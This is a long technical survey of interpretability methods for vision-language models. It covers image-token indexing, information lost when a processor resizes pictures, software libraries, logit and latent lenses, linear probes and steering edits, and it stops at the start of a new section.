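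CLIP's class token can throw off the number of image placeholders by one. LLaVA-1.5 drops this token, but the processor has settings for how many extra vectors the encoder produces and whether the model keeps them. If these settings don't match the model, the processor inserts 575 or 577 placeholders for 576 vectors, and the library stops with an error. The library raises no error if a researcher deliberately keeps the class token but forgets to change the index formula. Because the class token comes first, the patch in row r and column c becomes image token 1 + 24r + c instead of 24r + c.

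Truncation, which cuts the prompt to a maximum length, can also remove tokens the experiment needs. A limit of 512 tokens leaves the example prompt with 507 of its 576 placeholders and no question. The library detects the missing placeholders and fails. A limit of 590 keeps all the placeholders and passes the check, but removes "image?" and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues an unfinished question, and the final position holds "the".

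Prompts of different lengths in one batch need filler tokens, also called padding. Hugging Face recommends adding them on the left when LLaVA generates text for a batch. If another prompt in the batch is 12 tokens longer, the example's image starts at position 17 instead of 5, so a fixed offset points to the wrong tokens. With filler on the right, the image stays in place, but the shorter sequence ends in a filler token, so an experimenter who reads the last position gets a state unrelated to the answer.

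The chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation, differs between checkpoints. The LLaVA-1.5 format that Hugging Face documents has a space between the question and the assistant marker, whereas the vLLM example in the first section has a line break. Other LLaVA models use entirely different markers. Even models with the same architecture can need different text. Neo and colleagues note that UI-TARS-1.5-7B shares its model class with Qwen2.5-VL-7B but requires a different system prompt (the instructions at the start of the conversation) and additional special tokens. An offset measured on one of these two models may therefore be wrong for the other.

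SmolVLM's row markers also complicate indexing. Suppose a model places one marker before each row of W image tokens. The token in row r and column c is then at position start + r · (W + 1) + 1 + c, where start is the position of the first marker. A script that selects everything between the first and last image token also selects the markers, so an edit to that range changes positions that contain no part of the picture.

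Searching the token IDs for the image placeholder's ID deals with the filler, the template and the row markers at once. This ID is 32000 in LLaVA-1.5 and 151655 in Qwen2.5-VL. If the matching positions are stored in a list P, image token k is at position P[k]. The length of P should equal the number of image tokens the model produces. If the length is 1, the library expands the placeholder later, and the IDs cannot be used to locate anything after the image.

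### Details that disappear before the model runs

Finding the right token does not help if the processor has removed the detail. Shrinking a picture combines neighbouring pixels, so two different pictures can come out the same. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) presents AliasForge, a tool that constructs such pairs. The two pictures have different correct answers to the same question, but the processor turns them into identical tensors, the arrays of numbers that the model receives.

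The construction relies on the arithmetic of resizing. When a bicubic filter halves the width of a picture, each new pixel is a weighted sum of eight neighbouring pixels in its row, with these weights:

(−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3) / 256

Now add 20, −60, 60 and −20 to four neighbouring pixels. For a new pixel whose four middle weights fall on them, the change is

(29 · 20 − 111 · 60 + 111 · 60 − 29 · 20) / 256 = 0

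For the new pixel whose first four weights fall on them, it is

(−3 · 20 + 9 · 60 + 29 · 60 − 111 · 20) / 256 = 0

The changes also cancel in all the other new pixels that draw on these four, as long as the pattern starts at a suitable column (every second one is). Repeating the pattern along a row and over several rows forms a visible striped band. AliasForge draws two such bands in one picture and three in the other. A person can count them, but after the resize both pictures are the same as if they had no bands.

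The pattern must consist of whole numbers no larger than 255, the greatest possible difference between two 8-bit pixels. Whether one exists depends only on the filter and the ratio of the sizes, so Cakiroglu and colleagues could test a processor without running its model. They examined 20 configurations, each a published processor's bicubic resize from one stated size to another. A pattern exists for 17 of them, including those for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and all 17 shrink the picture by a whole number (2, 3, 4 or 6). The other three shrink it by 1.5 or 2.5. At 1.5, the pattern would need changes of more than five billion grey levels. Four of the 20 configurations use non-default sizes, so those four results do not describe normal use.

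The team then built the pairs and compared a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of everything the processor returned for each picture. The hashes matched for all 15 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all 10 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and all 20 for VisualPRM-8B, which receives nine tiles and a thumbnail. None of 147 control attempts matched. The team could compare word scores on 18 pairs, and the scores for the two pictures in each pair were identical.

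#### Why editing the language layers cannot help

In a pair of this kind, the encoder and the projector start from identical numbers, so every hidden state h(i, l) is the same for both pictures. An experimenter can delete tokens, block attention or add a steering vector, but the edit starts from the same states and has the same effect in both runs. Let p be the probability that the edited model answers "three". That answer is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so the average accuracy is

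½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

The edit can change p, but the average remains one half. More reasoning or an instruction to look again fails for the same reason.

The proof does not cover an edit that adds new information about the picture, such as hidden states from a run on a sharper crop. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried a simple version of this on 80 pairs, re-encoding the central part of each picture at higher resolution. Accuracy improved on 13 pairs, stayed the same on 60 and fell on 7. They used the same crop for every question, so a crop chosen to show the bands might do better.

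The detail may remain even when two tensors are similar. If they differ in even one value, some classifier could in principle tell them apart, although the model may not. A probe may also be too weak to find a fact that is present.

Exact matches are also rare in ordinary pictures. None of the 200 benchmark images the team examined had an original size that the processor would shrink by a whole-number factor. After the team resized them all to 896 × 896 pixels, 48 yielded a pair at the standard contrast, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8. Saving a picture as a JPEG can also destroy the match. AliasForge shows that information can vanish completely at this step, but does not measure how often that explains a model's mistakes.

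Ge and colleagues come closer to measuring ordinary losses. In their zooming experiments, they counted the errors that only the full-resolution crop corrected, after enlarging the shrunken pixels and other simpler remedies had failed. With about a seventeenth of the original pixels, these made up 23% of the corrected errors on V\*, 41% on ZoomBench, a similar benchmark, and 50% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. With a quarter of the pixels, the shares were 12%, 23% and 23%. These shares are upper limits, because trying more degrees of enlargement lowered them by 9–23 points. Still, if editing the tokens over small print has no effect, researchers should check the shrunken image before theorizing about the model.

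### What the software libraries handle

Several libraries handle part of this work. They differ in whether they can edit hidden states or only record them, and in how much image-specific support they provide.

Spectra reads and edits hidden states and includes tools for locating image tokens. It wraps Hugging Face's models and supports LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and SmolVLM. One function returns the range of image tokens, another returns the processed picture with its grid size, and others convert bounding boxes and object outlines to the processed picture's coordinates. Spectra shortens an example by Neo and colleagues, which copies the last row of image tokens from one run into another, from 50 lines of code to 22. The box conversion assumes that the processor only scales and shifts the picture, so it does not work when the processor splits the picture into tiles. Spectra's hooks cover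 the language model but not the image encoder.

NNsight is a general framework for reading and editing neural network internals. It should in principle work with any architecture, but Neo and colleagues report that users have had considerable difficulty applying it to vision-language models.

*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes VLM-Lens, a tool that records hidden states from 16 base models, including LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, InternVL, PaliGemma and Molmo. A configuration file names the model, the prompt and the layers, and the program stores the layers' outputs in a database. Each model has its own preprocessing code, including the chat template, and its own software environment, because different models often need conflicting versions of the same packages. VLM-Lens is convenient for training probes on many models, but it can't change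 hidden states, so experiments that do so need another tool.

TransformerLens is an older library that supported only text models until version 3.0 came out in April 2026, though Neo and colleagues still describe it as text-only. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that earlier versions rebuilt every model inside the library, so any deviation from the Hugging Face original was a possible source of bugs. The new TransformerBridge keeps the original model and attaches hooks to it through an adapter. It supports 48 architectures, including LLaVA.

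TransformerLens' image tests are limited. According to the page for its `transformer_lens.benchmarks.multimodal` module, they check that a run with an image gives valid scores of the right shape, that generation produces text, and that the recorded states are not empty. The functions accept a reference model but do not use it. Larson mentions a separate suite that compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model. The image tests would not detect that the processor had cropped a picture instead of padding it, so users have to do the comparison on images themselves.

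#### How weight folding changes hidden states

Earlier versions of TransformerLens rewrote a model's weights while loading it, to make the internal vectors easier to analyse. TransformerLens now leaves the weights unchanged by default, so that scores and hidden states match Hugging Face's. Users can still apply the old processing with `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The main processing steps, described in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, affect recorded vectors in different ways.

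Folding moves the learned scales of a normalisation step into the weights that follow it. Suppose the step divides a vector x by its length and multiplies each entry by a learned scale g, and a matrix W then acts on the result. Folding replaces W with W · diag(g) and removes g from the normalisation:

W · (g ⊙ x/‖x‖) = (W · diag(g)) · (x/‖x‖)

Here ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. The result is the same, but the vector between the two steps differs, so a hook there records different numbers.

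Centring subtracts the mean from the weights each layer uses to write to the residual stream, so that the entries of every contribution sum to zero. A hidden state of (3, 1, 2) would become (1, −1, 0), and its length would fall from 3.7 to 1.4. This does not affect the answer in models such as GPT-2, because their normalisation subtracts the mean anyway. In Vicuna and other Llama-type models, normalisation only rescales the vector, so centring would change what the model computes.

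A third step centres the unembedding, which subtracts the same amount from every word's score at a given position. The ranking and the probabilities stay the same, but the raw scores change, so an experimenter cannot compare them with scores from an unprocessed model.

Hidden states from a processed copy and a raw copy of a model are therefore not interchangeable. A probe or steering vector from one may fail on the other, and copying states between them mixes two coordinate systems. TransformerLens recommends the processing for measuring how much each layer contributes to a score and for the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to hidden states from intermediate layers. For the logit lens, Spectra instead applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the raw states, which already include the learned scales. This avoids the centring problem for LLaVA.

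The processing changes the weights in place, so undoing it requires reloading the model. Anyone who needs only the old hook names can set `no_processing=True`, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### Checks before the first edit

These checks take a few minutes on one picture, and it is worth repeating them for every new model, template or library version.

- Display the processed image. Reverse the normalisation of the pixel values, draw the result and look for missing edges, bars, distortion and unreadable text.
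- Draw the token grid over that image. Spectra has a function for this called `patch_overview`. To test the coordinates, paint a small square on the original at the chosen point, process both versions and see which patches differ.
- Print the token IDs. Count the placeholders, and decode the tokens just before and after the image as well as the one at the final position.
- Compare recorded states with the library's own. Transformers returns hidden states on request, and Spectra's developers test theirs against these entry by entry, within rounding error. The last entry may already include the final normalisation, as the first section explained.
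- Run the model with hooks attached but no edit, and confirm that it gives the same scores as the plain model. Then write a large constant into one early hidden state and confirm that the scores change. Remove the hooks and check that the original scores return.

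## Decoding image tokens into words without training

The hidden state of an image token in LLaVA-1.5-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a person can't tell from the numbers alone whether the patch shows a stop sign or sky. The quickest way to find out is to compare the state with vectors that already stand for words and look at the closest matches. Researchers call such a method a lens. It needs no labelled data or training, so an experimenter can try it as soon as they have correctly located the image tokens.

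### One procedure, three sets of reference vectors

Krojer and colleagues treat the common lenses as one procedure. It starts from a set of reference vectors r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, each with a label such as a word. To decode the hidden state h(i, l), it computes a score for every reference vector,

sⱼ = score(h(i, l), rⱼ)

and returns the labels with the highest scores, often the top five. The lenses differ in where the reference vectors come from and in how they compute the score.

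EmbeddingLens uses the input word embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for text tokens. The score of a word w with embedding e_w is the cosine similarity:

s_w = h · e_w / (‖h‖ ‖e_w‖)

The logit lens uses the unembedding, which has one row u_w for each vocabulary entry. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 for text-only models. It normalises the hidden state as the model does after its last layer, then takes the dot product:

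s_w = u_w · norm(h)

At layer 32 this is exactly how the model scores the next word. At an earlier layer l, it leaves out everything that the remaining layers would still add to the state:

h(i, 32) = h(i, l) + Σ [a(i, m) + f(i, m)], summed over the layers m from l+1 to 32

The logit lens treats the sum as zero, which usually distorts an early state more than a late one.

LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues introduced, compares the state with hidden states of words in real sentences. The team ran about three million short captions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with descriptions of their parts, through the language model. They stored the hidden states of the words at eight layers, with at most 20 states per vocabulary entry and layer. If g(t, m) is the stored state of word t after layer m, the score is

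s(t, m) = h(i, l) · g(t, m) / (‖h(i, l)‖ ‖g(t, m)‖)

Layers l and m can differ, so an image token at the input can match a word from a middle layer. The label is the matched word and its caption. In one example, a patch of a church tower matches "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". Building the index for one language model took about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes of storage. In a test on three models, the share of image tokens that gave fitting words fell only from 72% to 67% when the index kept 1% of the stored states.

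The choice between a dot product and a cosine can change the decoded word. If a hidden state is (2, 2) and the reference vectors are (1, 1) for "dog" and (3, 0) for "the", the dot product is higher for "the" (6 versus 4), but the cosine is higher for "dog" (1 versus 0.71). The logit lens uses dot products, so a word with a long unembedding row can score well at many positions regardless of what the image shows there. The length of the image vector, which is very large in LLaVA, does not affect how any of the three lenses ranks words.

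### The logit lens on LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 as it processed 170 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators have outlined and named everyday objects. Each photograph contained an object of 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels. At every layer, the team checked whether the highest-scoring word at each patch over the object was the object's name. The word was correct at an average of 23.7% of these patches in the best layer for each photograph. The best layer was on average layer 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer.

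Some of the words were more specific than the name. Patches of a sweater gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", which fit the garment and the diamonds and crosses in its pattern. The same test on Qwen2-VL-2B with 253 photographs gave only 6.5%, and the best layer averaged 25.1 of 29.

Neo and colleagues found it surprising that the lens works on image tokens at all. In a text model, training rewards the last hidden state at every position for predicting the next word, so the states move towards the unembedding rows of likely words as they pass through the layers. LLaVA's training rewards only the words of the answer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, work out what this means for an image token s. The training loss does not depend on h(s, 32) at all, so its gradient there is exactly zero. One layer earlier, a signal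 can arrive only through text positions j that attend to the image token:

‖∇L at h(s, 31)‖ ≤ C · Σⱼ ‖∇L at h(j, 32)‖ · w(j, s)

C is a constant, and w(j, s) is the weight that position j gives to the image token in the last layer. Where this weight is small, training barely affects the state.

One explanation is that the language layers treat image tokens much as they treat words. Vicuna's layers learned from text to turn the state at each position into a prediction of the next word. If they do the same with image tokens, the logit lens may return a word that would follow the content of the patch rather than a word for that content. Krojer and colleagues found examples in pictures of written text, such as a patch where LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

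### What the 23.7% measures

Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises the score. An object of 25,000 square pixels in a 640 × 480 photograph covers about 35 patches if the processor pads the image. Suppose the lens has a 20% chance of naming the object at each patch in each of ten late layers. The share of patches where it names the object would then vary between layers by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 · 0.8 / 35), or about 7 points. If the layers varied independently, the best of the ten would average about 30%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller, but 23.7% is still higher than any single fixed layer would reach. Picking the layer on one set of photographs and reporting the score on another avoids this inflation.

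The strict matching rule, by contrast, lowers the figure. If the label is "sweater", a patch that gives "diam" counts as a failure, and so does one that gives a synonym or a word for part of the object. The figure therefore overestimates what one layer gives but underestimates how many patches give a fitting word.

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) also checked words against COCO labels, but they used EmbeddingLens, which they call EmbedLens, and counted a match if the label was among the top five words. Only about 2% of the tokens over an object matched its label at the input, and about 10% did after layer 7. In the four models they compared, EmbedLens found more correct labels than the logit lens in early and middle layers.

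A low share can also be accurate, because many image tokens may contain nothing specific to the picture. Fan and colleagues grouped the projected vectors of 10,000 COCO photographs by similarity. One small group was nearly identical across pictures, with cosine similarities above 0.99, so it can hold almost no information about any particular one. A much larger group, about 30% of the total, was also nearly the same across pictures and lay far from the word embeddings. EmbedLens returned punctuation and word fragments for this larger group. Together the two groups made up about 40% of the image tokens.

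### LatentLens and the middle layers

Krojer and colleagues compared the three lenses on 15 vision-language models. They built nine by training a projector for every pairing of three image encoders and three language models, keeping everything else frozen. The other six were published models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each model, they sampled 100 patches and decoded them at a range of layers. They then gave GPT-5 the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words from one lens. They counted the image token as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one word fitted.

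Averaged over models and layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 55–62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33–35% on the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine models that the team trained, but reached 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of those built on OLMo. LatentLens gave similar values at those layers, so its main advantage is in the early and middle layers.

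At the input, image tokens were usually closest to stored text states from the middle layers of the language model. In the model that combines OLMo with the image encoder SigLIP, most of these nearest states came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the image tokens were taken from. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and it also occurred in all six published models. They stored text states from only eight layers, with none between 8 and 16, so the matches identify the closest layer only roughly.

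A likely reason is that image tokens change more slowly across layers than text tokens. In the nine frozen models, the cosine similarity between an image token and its input vector often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. A word starts with the same embedding in every sentence and gains context in the first layers. The image encoder has already mixed each patch with its surroundings, so the projected vector starts out more like a word in context.

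Retraining experiments also suggest that the early layers do little necessary processing of image tokens. Fan and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which image tokens skip the first layers. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the original model, 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. However, the retrained models could have adapted to skipping those layers.

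### How much the judge accepts

The 68% depends on what GPT-5 accepts as a fitting word. To check its verdicts, the researchers themselves rated 1,020 cases from all three lenses. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the human raters in 84.4% of cases. Part of this agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The reported κ of 0.68 implies that p_e was about 0.51. GPT-5's agreement with the human majority was roughly two thirds of the way from chance to perfect, and it disagreed with the majority in about one case in six.

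The raters and GPT-5 were also both generous, accepting words that named something elsewhere in the picture or a mood or activity that went with it. In a sample pooled from ten models, about 65% of the accepted words named something visible in the patch, 19% were abstract, and 16% referred to another part of the picture. A token that counts as interpretable may therefore reveal little about its own patch.

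Two controls suggest roughly how high a score can get when the decoded words carry little content. A projector trained for only 100 steps, hardly more than a random one, reached 12% with LatentLens. A model trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of a picture reached about 38%, and the words that passed were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The two larger published models scored no higher than this second control, at 33–35%. Their decoded words may still be more specific, but the percentage alone cannot show whether they are.

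The comparison between lenses also slightly favours LatentLens. LatentLens can return only words from descriptions of photographs, while the vocabulary lenses also choose among fragments of code and pieces of words. It could also join a fragment to its neighbours in the caption, so GPT-5 received "belfry" where another lens would have given "elf". These advantages probably explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it, since the barely trained projector had them too and reached only 12%.

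### When the lens fails

The vocabulary lenses can miss information that is present. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a projector of about 50 million. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the projector's output, told object patches from background patches with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it ranked a random object patch above a random background patch 96% of the time. The team also gave the model pictures of a dog on grass and compared the logit-lens scores of "dog" and "grass" at each patch. In the early layers "grass" scored higher than "dog" even on the dog, which on its own would suggest that the model recognises the dog only later. The Jacobian lens, which takes the remaining layers into account, found the dog far earlier.

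The logit lens can also return a fitting word for the wrong reason. The same team measured how often "dog" outscored "cat" on the dogs in six pictures and on the cats in six others. Until about layer 45 of 78, "dog" often outscored "cat" on the cats as well. A test on dog pictures alone would have suggested that the lens was finding dogs, when the model simply favoured the word. A few pictures without the object are enough to check for this. In three smaller models built on Qwen3, however, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens in the late layers, so a lens that works on one model may be the wrong choice for another.

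*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports a different problem in late layers (26–28), where the logit lens decoded many patches as commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component that the image states shared with text, the same patches gave "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These are selected examples without an overall score, but they fit the idea that late layers prepare the next word, and the most common next words are short and carry little meaning.

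Training a correction for each layer does not solve the logit lens's problem with image tokens. Krojer and colleagues tried the Tuned Lens, which learns a linear adjustment so that an earlier layer's state gives the same word probabilities as the last layer's state. Across four models, the share of interpretable tokens ranged from 1.8 points higher to 9.1 points lower than with the logit lens. The last layer's state is a poor target for image tokens because training doesn't reward it for naming the patch.

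### Words in the wrong place

If every patch has a score for "cat", the scores form a map of the picture. For LLaVA-1.5 and the prompt in the first section, the value of the map at row r and column c is

M(r, c) = P("cat" | h(5 + 24r + c, l))

where P is the probability that the logit lens assigns to the word. If the hidden state at each position described its own patch, the map would be bright on the cat and dark elsewhere.

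Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that these maps often don't match the object well. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B they were patchy, with high values on background patches and gaps on the object. To measure the match, they kept the above-average values in each map and compared the resulting outline with the true outline of the object that a phrase described. On RefCOCO, a benchmark of such phrases, the overlap (the shared area as a percentage of the combined area) was 59.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 63.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On two harder versions it was 49–53%. The maps therefore lose some of their locality but keep much of it.

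They attribute the loss to the language layers, where image tokens mix with text and image information moves into the text tokens. Mixing with text can hardly be the cause for their prompts, because the image comes before the question and the causal mask keeps image tokens from attending to later text. Image information does move into the text tokens, but it also stays in the image tokens, because attention adds information to the position that attends and leaves the source unchanged. However, image tokens can take in information from one another, and the image encoder has already mixed them before they enter the language model. Together with the missing training signal in the last layer, this could explain why a word for the cat turns up on the carpet. Neo and colleagues also saw number words, possibly object counts, at background patches.

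As a remedy, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki add a second term to the training loss. For a word v, the set P of all N image tokens and the subset O of n tokens over the object, it is

L_lens = −(1/n) Σ log p(v | s), over s in O, − (1/(N − n)) Σ log(1 − p(v | s)), over s in P but not in O

where p(v | s) is the logit-lens probability at the last layer. The first sum rewards the model for decoding "cat" on the cat, and the second penalises it for decoding "cat" anywhere else. With this term at half weight, the overlap on RefCOCO rose to 67.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and 71.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave 61.2% and 65.1%.

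This loss trains the model to produce sharper maps, so the sharper maps are no evidence of where the original model kept its information. The improvement in answers is more informative. On POPE, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 86.8% before fine-tuning, 90.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93.9% after fine-tuning with the extra term. On VQAv2, it was 80.5%, 80.6% and 80.9%. Image states in the last layer cannot affect the answer, so any gain must come from changes to weights that also shape earlier states and the text positions.

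Hidden states do not necessarily become less local in later layers. In the nine frozen models that Krojer and colleagues studied, the share of accepted words that named something visible in the patch stayed roughly constant from the first layer to the last. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this share fell from as much as 78% to 62% in the last two layers, but the words that replaced them were mostly abstract rather than names of objects elsewhere in the picture.

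### Decodable information may go unused

A lens only reads hidden states, so it cannot show whether the model's answer depends on what the lens decodes. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge this limit for LatentLens. In their experiments, image tokens were about as interpretable in models with the image encoder DINOv2 as in models with CLIP, but the DINOv2 models wrote much poorer captions (4.3–4.5 against 6.6–7.1 on a ten-point scale).

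Another drawback of the logit lens is that it works best on image tokens in late layers, when they have few layers left in which to affect the output. Neo and colleagues' best layer for LLaVA-1.5 leaves six or seven layers in which other positions could still attend to the image token.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often a model gets an answer wrong although the right one can be decoded from its image tokens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For a yellow car, they applied the logit lens to the image tokens over the car and computed, for each token and layer, the share of other colour words that ranked below "yellow":

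s = (number of competing words ranked below "yellow") / (number of competing words)

A small classifier combined the layers' scores to predict whether the colour was present, and a second did the same for the object. Both classifiers gave positive results for 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's.

The classifiers make mistakes, so the team also derived a lower limit on the share of errors made with the evidence present. Let m be the share of errors in which the classifiers find no evidence, and m′ the same share after the researchers add noise to the object. If the classifiers find no evidence at least as often when it is missing as when noise is added, it can be missing in at most m/m′ of the errors. For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the reported limit implies that m′ is about 69%, so the evidence would be missing in at most 22.5% of errors and present in at least 77.5%. For Qwen,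 the lower limit is 61.0%.

In this result, evidence being "there" means only that classifiers could decode it when given the object's location and a short list of possible answers. The model had to find the object and produce the word unaided. The team therefore also increased the attention from text tokens to the object's image tokens at every layer. This corrected only 25.2% of the errors with decodable evidence, though that was about twice the 12% rate for the other errors.

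## Probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A lens can only find what its reference vectors represent. Researchers can instead train a decoder on recorded hidden states. A linear probe learns to predict one chosen fact, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features that nobody specified beforehand, and a transcoder uses such features to imitate a feed-forward network. A trained decoder can be more sensitive than a lens, but it may also pick up patterns that the model never uses.

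### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a score for each class from a hidden state h and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(class | h) = softmax(A · h + b)

The matrix A has one row per class, and b is a list of offsets. The probe performs the model's last step with learned rows in place of the unembedding's rows for words.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained such probes on LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 that also joins CLIP to Vicuna-7B. The task was ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each photograph they averaged the hidden states of all N image tokens at one layer and gave the probe the result:

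h̄(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ h(i, l)

Probes at layers throughout the model classified pictures about as well as classifiers trained directly on the output of self-supervised image encoders. The language layers therefore preserve information about what kind of thing a picture shows. That information may already have come from CLIP, which processed the picture before the first language layer ran.

#### Did the probe learn the task itself?

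With enough labelled examples, a probe may solve a task by memorising instead of finding an answer the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to name the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

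selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real task was 0.1 points higher than the linear probe's, but it could have scored nearly as well by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

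Selectivity also depends on the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the trained model's states make words easy to recognise, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

For images, the control has to suit the property being probed. A probe that predicts an object's colour could recognise a banana and guess yellow without any information about that banana's colour. One control would assign a random colour to each kind of object, so that every banana is labelled blue and every bus pink. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, it can score well by memorising a colour for each kind of object. Testing on green bananas, or on kinds of objects absent from the training data, would check for this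 more directly.

The ImageNet experiment tests the probe on new photographs, so memorising individual pictures does not help. The probe could still combine cues such as fur, ear shape and grass into "beagle" even if the model never does so. Rajaram and colleagues compared their probes with classifiers on image encoders, but that comparison does not rule this out.

#### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe can also miss information that a hidden state contains. Suppose the state holds the colours of two objects as the numbers x and y, each 1 for red and −1 for blue. The objects match at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and differ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe for "same colour" stays at chance, although the product x · y gives the answer. In its summary of the research on probes, *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result as only weak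 evidence of absence. Such a result shows that a linear probe could not decode the property at the chosen place.

A more flexible probe would solve this example, but it can also learn the task by itself more easily. Reporting both a linear and a non-linear probe, each with a control task, shows where the result depends on the choice of probe.

#### What averaging removes

Averaging over image tokens discards information before the probe runs. An object that covers 4 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would contribute 0.7% of the average if all the vectors were equally long. Their lengths differ, so a few very long vectors may dominate the result.

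The average also loses which properties belong together. Assume that the state of each object is simply the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. A red cube with a blue ball then gives the same average as a blue cube with a red ball:

½ [(red + cube) + (blue + ball)] = ½ [(blue + cube) + (red + ball)]

Real states are not exact sums, so some of the difference may survive, but a probe on the average has less to work with. The alternative is a probe that learns which tokens to read. It scores each token against a learned query vector q and takes a weighted average:

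h_pooled = Σᵢ wᵢ h(i, l), with w = softmax(q · h)

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applied a probe of this kind to all the patch vectors and recovered 92.2% of the information about which features belong to which object. When the object was in the picture, the highest weight almost always fell on its patch.

### From decoding to editing

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-NeXT uses the class information that their probes found. They did not edit along the probes' weights, because these may not point in the direction in which the classes differ. For example, states might consist of two numbers, where class A averages 1 higher than class B on the first and the classes have the same average on the second. If the random variation in the two numbers is equal in size and has a correlation of 0.9, the best linear classifier weights them in the ratio 1 to −0.9, using the second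 number to cancel noise in the first. Adding these weights to a state would also change the second number, although the classes do not differ on it.

The team instead subtracted the average state of one class from that of another and added the difference to every image token at one layer:

v = mean of h̄(l) over the target class − mean of h̄(l) over the original class

h′(i, l) = h(i, l) + α · v

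The experiments used random pairs of ImageNet classes and varied the edit strength α. GPT-4o mini rated how coherent each answer was and how far it had moved towards the target class, and human raters largely agreed with its scores. The edits moved the answers towards the target class while keeping parts of the original scene. A picture of hay bales on a farm, pushed towards "pizza", produced a description of an outdoor picnic. A picture of two lions, pushed towards "backpack", produced a description of two people in lion costumes and, at higher strength, of two people wearing backpacks.

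The team tried two directions taken from text, but neither did better than a random vector. One was the difference between the unembedding rows of the two class names, which are the logit lens's reference vectors. The other was the difference between the hidden states of the names as text. So even when a lens finds a word at an image token, the word's vector may not be able to edit what the model reads there. Rajaram and colleagues point out that text-like features are more common in late layers, where LLaVA-NeXT no longer uses the image tokens for captions.

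#### Where the image moves into the text tokens

The edits had the most effect in early layers and were weaker in later ones. To find out why, the team zeroed the hidden states of all image tokens at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the descriptions, but after layer 12 of 32 it made almost no difference. The team concluded that image information moves into text tokens in the early to middle layers.

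Their measure is too weak to establish that conclusion, because it scored whether the description was coherent, not whether it matched the picture. A model that has lost part of the image may still write fluent sentences. Some of the damage in the early layers could also come from the zeros themselves, which are unfamiliar input. The fading effect of the edits does support the conclusion, because it was measured by what the answer was about.

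### When the model has the fact and answers wrongly

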